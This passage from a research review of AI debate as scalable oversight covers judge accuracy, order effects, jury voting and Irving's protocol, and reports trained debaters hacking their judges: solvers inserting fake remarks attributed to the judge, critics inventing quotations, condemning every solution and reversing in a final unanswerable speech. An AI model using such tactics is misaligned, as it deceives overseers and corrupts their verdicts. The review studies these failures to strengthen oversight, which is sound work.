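Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma became significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent, and it was not significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

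The order of the arguments strongly influenced the small models. Llama chose the right statement 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for it came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. Much of their loss of accuracy is therefore unrelated to what the debaters argued. Experimenters can detect this by presenting every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

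To give the models more room to improve, the researchers also told them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent. But it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent when that model was told to hold the false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. A judge that did not change its mind may simply have been following its instructions.

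Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge must give up an existing belief. This would fit the results for stories, where the judge starts with no information. They also think debate may help only when the gap between judge and debater is neither too small nor too large. Human judges complicate that idea, because they benefited even though they presumably knew much less than the debaters.

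### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues tested whether combining several judges' answers would correct individual mistakes. They grouped the answers of people who had independently read the same debate into 72 sets of three and took the majority vote in each, then repeated the calculation with more weight for confident judges.

| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
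|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both voting results improved significantly (p = .028). Some improvement is what probability theory predicts. If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

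p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 57.6 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 61.3 per cent of the time. Voting helps less if the same argument misleads all of them. For example, if all three miss the same change in the meaning of "displacement", they will all vote for the wrong answer.

After groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy was almost unchanged, but their confidence had risen from 66 to 71. Discussions with two AI models brought small gains that were not statistically significant. One person in a group might notice an equivocation and explain it to the others, but the experiment did not test this.

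For AI judges, the composition of the group mattered more than its size. In one set of panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and some copies were assigned true beliefs and others false ones. Requiring three copies to agree reduced the group's accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different judges, drawn from five models, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of seven copies. Increasing a panel from three to seven judges did not significantly improve its final accuracy.

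In the seven-copy panels, minority judges who held the true belief abandoned the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who held the false belief adopted the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In diverse panels, minority judges abandoned the right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and adopted it 27.8 per cent of the time. However, the diverse judges also had different demographic descriptions in their instructions, so it is unclear whether the variety of models made the difference.

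### Contested claims and prior beliefs

Most people in the study by Carro and colleagues had no strong opinion about mirror-image molecules. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied claims about COVID-19, on which people do have strong opinions. The researchers recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks.

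Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true, and judges could ask them questions. The debaters had relevant sources that the judges could not see, so the judges lacked information as well as expertise. Each judge assessed several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after | Debate's final lead (points) |
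|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5 per cent of the time. Among sceptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant.

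Debate therefore helped even judges with strong prior beliefs. But trusting mainstream science gave judges little protection against a single persuasive adviser, because they could still not know whether a particular claim about masks was accurate.

Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time after debates, about as often as people. When the researchers gave it the human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent if the debaters knew these details and 77.3 per cent if they didn't. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI judges with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as people.

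A debater could equivocate on some of these claims. For example, a debater could treat the claim about masks as covering all cloth masks, then say it meant typical ones when the opponent cited a well-made one. Judges could ask which meaning the debater intended, but the debater would already know the opponent's argument and could choose the meaning that avoids it. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the debaters' methods of persuasion. Both models found conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of debates, and inconsistencies or fallacies in 7 or 8 per cent. The study doesn't report changes of meaning as a separate category.

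### Comparing the designs

The four experiments test different things under the name of debate:

| Experiment | What makes the judge weaker | Who assigns positions | Baseline | Could a debater equivocate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, text-only sets with nothing hidden | Less capable model | The researchers | Consultancy and answering directly | Yes, but training in honesty may have discouraged it |
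| Elasky and colleagues | Less capable model | Nobody: the proposer writes a solution and the critic agrees or disagrees | Open consultancy | Yes in the arguments, but not about the submitted solution |
| Carro and colleagues | Lack of expertise, or a less capable model | The researchers | The judge's earlier answer and consultancy | Only within one coherent line of argument |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lack of expertise and no access to the sources | The researchers | The judge's earlier answer and consultancy | Apparently yes, though judges could ask questions |

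*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles the situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But a consultant with an assigned answer is an easy baseline to beat. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem, and the two studies with human judges partly avoid it by also recording what each judge believed beforehand.

Letting debaters choose their positions also removes much of the pressure to deceive. A critic who sees that a solution is correct can agree with it, whereas a debater assigned a wrong answer has to defend it. Assigned positions are therefore better for studying dishonest tactics, if the debaters are good at using them.

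None of these experiments trained debaters to win or asked them to look for ambiguous claims, though players in OpenAI's physics debates did look for them. Nobody counted how often the debaters changed the meaning of a word. A judge's success in these experiments shows that it can handle the arguments models produce when told to be persuasive.

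## Judges' errors and debaters trained to win

A debater trained on a judge's verdicts learns to make whatever arguments win, including ones that win only because the judge makes systematic errors. Researchers call exploiting these errors "judge hacking."

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger for AI agents that do safety research. Optimisation would concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

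An invented example shows how quickly this could happen in debate. Suppose a dishonest debater knows 1,000 arguments for wrong answers. The judge sees through 990 of them 99 per cent of the time, but the other ten are equivocations, which the judge sees through only 40 per cent of the time. If the debater uses all the arguments equally often, the judge is wrong in 1.6 per cent of debates. Suppose also that each round of training reweights the arguments in proportion to how often each one wins. Equivocations grow from 1 per cent of the debater's arguments to 38 per cent after one round and 97 per cent after two. By then the judge is wrong in 58 per cent of debates, despite being no worse at spotting either kind of argument.

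### Detective stories with altered arguments

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured how far a debater's manner of arguing can move a verdict. They used four detective puzzles with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the puzzle had suspected most. The judges had not read the story and learned the facts from the debaters, who each recounted the case, made an argument and gave a rebuttal.

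The researchers produced 68 debates, four of them unaltered. In each of the other 64, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgement. They used four kinds of alteration:

- anchoring, which ties the argument to the facts the judge heard first
- verbosity, which adds length and supporting detail
- jargon, which makes the argument sound expert
- fallacies, which replace sound reasoning with a shortcut

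Equivocation was not among the seven fallacies they used. The closest was false moral equivalence, in which a debater calls a minor fault by the name of a serious one and treats the two as equally bad. This stretches the word's meaning, but the meaning need not change from one step of the argument to the next.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. The table shows how often they sided with the debater who spoke first.

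| Whose case the researchers altered | Judges | Sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 72 | 70.8% |
| The first speaker's | 148 | 66.9% |
| The second speaker's | 149 | 49.7% |

The first speaker won 17.2 percentage points more often when the alteration was in their own case than when it was in their opponent's. Half of this difference, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the altered side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated shift for the four kinds of alteration ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone. The study is therefore evidence that such alterations generally help the side that uses them, but much weaker evidence that fallacies do.

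Compared with the unaltered debates, an alteration helped the second speaker but not the first. This could be due to chance, because few people judged the unaltered debates.

### How far the result carries over

Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge every debate, and kept an altered version only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. In a debate about a missing trophy, five of the six models chose the culprit in the unaltered version, but none did after the researchers added jargon to the case against the innocent suspect. This selection resembles training, which also keeps the arguments that succeed. But it means the 8.6 points do not measure how much a typical wordy or fallacious argument would sway people.

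The design also left out debate's main protection, the opponent's chance to reply. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent never answered the altered argument. An honest debater who could point out a fallacy might have reduced the effect. A reply might also reduce the effect of equivocation, which an honest debater can often describe, even if the judge doesn't always follow the explanation.

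The judges named the culprit in only about half of the debates, whether altered or not. The alterations did not lower accuracy overall because the researchers altered cases against culprits as often as cases against innocent suspects. A dishonest debater trained to win would use such alterations only to support wrong answers, although an honest debater could learn to use them too.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of speaking. However, each story was run in only one order, so the two stories in which the real culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier for people to judge. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to run every story in both orders.

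Judges' confidence was no guide to their accuracy, and those who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half of the time. But in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, confident verdicts were correct more often than less confident ones. A supervisor who keeps only confident verdicts therefore needs to check that confidence predicts accuracy in the debates in question, especially if the debaters have learned to sound convincing.

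### Judges who noticed something wrong

After giving their verdicts, judges said which side had seemed more biased. Of the 297 people who read an altered debate, 88 identified the altered side. They had sided with it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the alteration may have protected them, or they may have called that side biased because they had already decided against it. These 88 judges were no better than the rest at naming the culprit. Almost half of the people who read an unaltered debate also reported bias, so a vague sense of bias would be a poor reason to rule against a debater.

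Many judges also explained their verdicts in writing. Among those who had read altered debates, eight based their decision on an inconsistency. Only two of those eight chose the altered side, compared with 119 of the other 188. This fits the reasoning behind cross-examination, which gives judges a contradiction to notice so that they don't have to weigh two persuasive cases.

It is only a hint, though. If those eight people had been as easy to sway as the others, there would still have been about a 3 per cent chance that two or fewer of them chose the altered side. The researchers also compared eight kinds of reason, which made it more likely that at least one would stand out by chance. All the explanations based on inconsistency came from the story that judges found easiest. The researchers' definition of inconsistency also covers contradictions in a story or in testimony, such as a suspect's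 account that does not add up. Spotting one of those is different from noticing that a debater has used "the iceberg" in two senses.

### Debaters trained on verdicts

Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use particular tricks. Other researchers have trained debaters on verdicts and observed what they learned.

In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to imitate human verdicts. They reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the judge became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while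 the consultants tended to quote less and repeated themselves more.

The debaters' rebuttals seem to have helped the judge little. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent after reading speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. This is discouraging where a debater equivocates, because a judge who hears both sides of the iceberg debate still needs someone to point out that the meaning of "displacement" has changed.

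In a more demanding test in 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both solver and critic in their mathematics game, with a weaker model as the judge. They compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training that used an answer key instead of a judge.

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who read only the solution | 72.6% |
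| A judge who also read a criticism | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but it mattered more later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge. For example, by the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained fake remarks attributed to the judge or an opponent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

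With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because, without an answer key, nobody could tell when to stop training.

The solver's tricks also worked on problems it had not seen. When the researchers trained models on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas each problem requires its own mathematics. Equivocation could carry over in the same way, because a debater who learns to wait for the attack before choosing a meaning can use that method on any subject.

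### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, its criticisms became much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They limited criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward for going over. Even at 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy held up.

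The limits stop the critic from winning by length, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits can also prevent it from explaining a subtle error clearly. An honest critic in the iceberg debate would need about 16 words to say that "displacement" covers the ice and the trapped air below the waterline and not the ice alone. A 50-word limit would then leave about 34 words to show where the opponent's argument switches from one meaning to the other. Barnes and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 250-character limit.

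Longer speeches give debaters room to define terms, but also to add padding that sways the judge. Cross-examination can partly solve this problem, because debaters can settle a definition through questions that the judge reads only if they become relevant. Kenton and colleagues did not test cross-examination.

They did test an extra speech, in which the solver could answer the criticism. They weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. With the extra speech, the judge stayed more accurate and paid more attention to the mathematics. The solver's rebuttals also became more aggressive.

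The invented quotations show why cross-examination needs a trustworthy record. The honest debater's best evidence of equivocation is what the opponent said earlier. If debaters can make up quotations, a dishonest one can accuse an honest opponent of a contradiction that never happened. The rules of Barnes and colleagues avoid this by labelling who wrote each passage and guaranteeing that numbered text is exact.

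In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic model for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, as given by an answer key. The critic could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. An honest debater who has spotted an equivocation might have the same trouble convincing a judge.

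### Critics who learned to make bad objections

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They too trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions before a judge. The solver became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

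The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh and emotional language. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then condemned it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

This last tactic could also fool the judge in cross-examination, which relies on the judge to penalise a debater who contradicts themselves. Here the judge could see the critic's contradiction but was still persuaded by the critic's language. That judge was a small, weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a better one might have given the contradiction more weight. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

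The solver kept improving while the judge got worse, which is possible as long as correct solutions win more often than wrong ones. If a judge accepts only 10 per cent of correct solutions but 2 per cent of wrong ones, it is wrong about most of the correct solutions. The solver is still five times as likely to win with a correct one, so training continues to favour correct answers. That would change if some way of presenting a wrong answer, such as an equivocation, won more than 10 per cent of the time.

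Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game. The critic earned a reward only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it always spoke last. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver shows that its objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make the game robust or only lead to subtler tricks. Their plots show one set of training runs with a single random seed, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

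Kenton and colleagues think their results differ from those of Wells and colleagues because their problems were harder. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, so they had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both the solver and the critic had more to learn. Their word limits may also have mattered, since the critic dominated the game without them.

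In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training with less computation by generating many responses and keeping those the judge rated highest. This made the solver more accurate on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Where it also led the solver to exploit the judge, extra rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. Improving the critic as well as the solver made no measurable difference.

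Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave no advantage over having no critic. One possible reason is that selecting from a model's existing responses rarely finds a trick the model almost never uses, while long training can make that trick common. If so, selection, which takes less computation, could miss a form of equivocation that debaters discover only after long training.

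### Judging complaints about ambiguity

The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to complain that the wording of problems was ambiguous, for example about whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

That is mildly encouraging, because a dishonest debater could use false complaints about ambiguity to discredit an honest one. But it doesn't show that the judge can recognise a justified complaint, since a judge that ignored every remark about wording would also have resisted these critics. The complaints were also about the question, not about a phrase whose meaning the solver had changed during the argument.

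Researchers could test whether an AI judge notices equivocation by writing pairs of arguments that differ only in whether a key phrase keeps its meaning throughout. Critics would claim that the meaning had changed in both arguments, and a useful judge would accept that claim only where the meaning did change. Researchers could then train debaters against that judge and repeat the test to see whether the judge can still tell the two arguments apart.

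Mathematics is a favourable setting for all these training experiments because each final answer has one meaning. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question is subjective or nobody can verify its answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments.

### Giving the honest side a way to overrule the judge

Choosing more knowledgeable judges would help, but only up to a point. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes earlier work in which simple forms of oversight had seemed effective, and finds that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

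Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that could give correct results even if the judge has some blind spots that nobody can locate. He assumes that these blind spots are rare:

probability that the judge is wrong about a question drawn from μ ≤ ε

Here μ is some distribution of questions and ε is a small number, such as 1 per cent. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a set of questions, containing at most a fraction ε of those in μ, on which he may replace the judge's answers with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds up whichever permitted answers Bob replaces.

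In the iceberg debate, Alice needs the judge to accept that displacement increases and that an increase makes the tub overflow. If either question is in Bob's set, he can reverse the judge's answer and defeat her argument without persuading the judge that the meaning of "displacement" has changed.

Bob can do the same to a correct argument that depends on one step. The method therefore favours stable arguments, as prover-estimator debate does, and most mathematical proofs would do badly under it.

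Bob's set is far too large to write down, so Irving borrows the idea behind cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob at the start, and this copy decides, one question at a time, whether Bob may replace the answer. The system resets the copy after each question, so its decisions can't depend on what has happened in the debate. Researchers can test the copy on a random sample from μ to check that it doesn't claim too many questions. The difficulty is that the copy must in effect have worked out its whole strategy in advance.

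### Which questions count

If μ covers the questions people ordinarily meet, they may be wrong about only 1 per cent of them, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards the strange questions in that 1 per cent. Researchers could instead observe which questions trained debaters put to judges and define μ as those. They would then have to assume that judges are rarely wrong about those questions, and judge hacking is a reason to doubt that.

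In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that, for some questions, a larger team of experts with more time could give better answers, which would provide some evidence about ε. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by what keeps debate useful and not by what is safe.

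Dai also worried that Bob would have too much power. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and one in 10,000 questions in μ is about floating ice. Bob could replace every answer about floating ice using only a hundredth of his allowance. If Alice's argument in a debate about an iceberg depended on those answers, she could never win, even if she was right.

Equivocation is also a problem for this method because, like the other formal protocols, it assumes that each question has one correct answer. A judge who says that the iceberg's displacement increases is not clearly wrong, so researchers would have to attach a definition to each question before they could count errors. Bob could overrule the judge on questions he suspects are ambiguous, but nobody could tell whether he had used up his allowance on real mistakes.

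### Juries

Another proposal is to have several judges who make different mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in a 2026 paper that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, voting made human judges more accurate but did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges.

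The number of judges matters less than whether they get the same questions wrong. Suppose each of three judges is always wrong on 10 per cent of questions and right on the rest.

| Where the three judges err | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| On the same questions | 10% |
| On questions that overlap only by chance | 2.8% |
| On entirely different questions | 0% |

Adding judges can make errors more likely on a question that misleads most people. If each judge independently has a 60 per cent chance of missing an equivocation, a majority of three will miss it 65 per cent of the time and a majority of seven 71 per cent.

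A jury also gives debaters a reason to look for the 2.8 per cent of questions on which two judges err together, if training rewards them for winning a majority. Copies of one AI model would be especially easy to exploit in this way, because they share the same weaknesses. People differ more, but speakers of the same language may all tend to read "the iceberg" in whichever sense makes a sentence true. A jury chosen for varied opinions could still miss that change of meaning. A member who understands buoyancy might notice it but could be outvoted.
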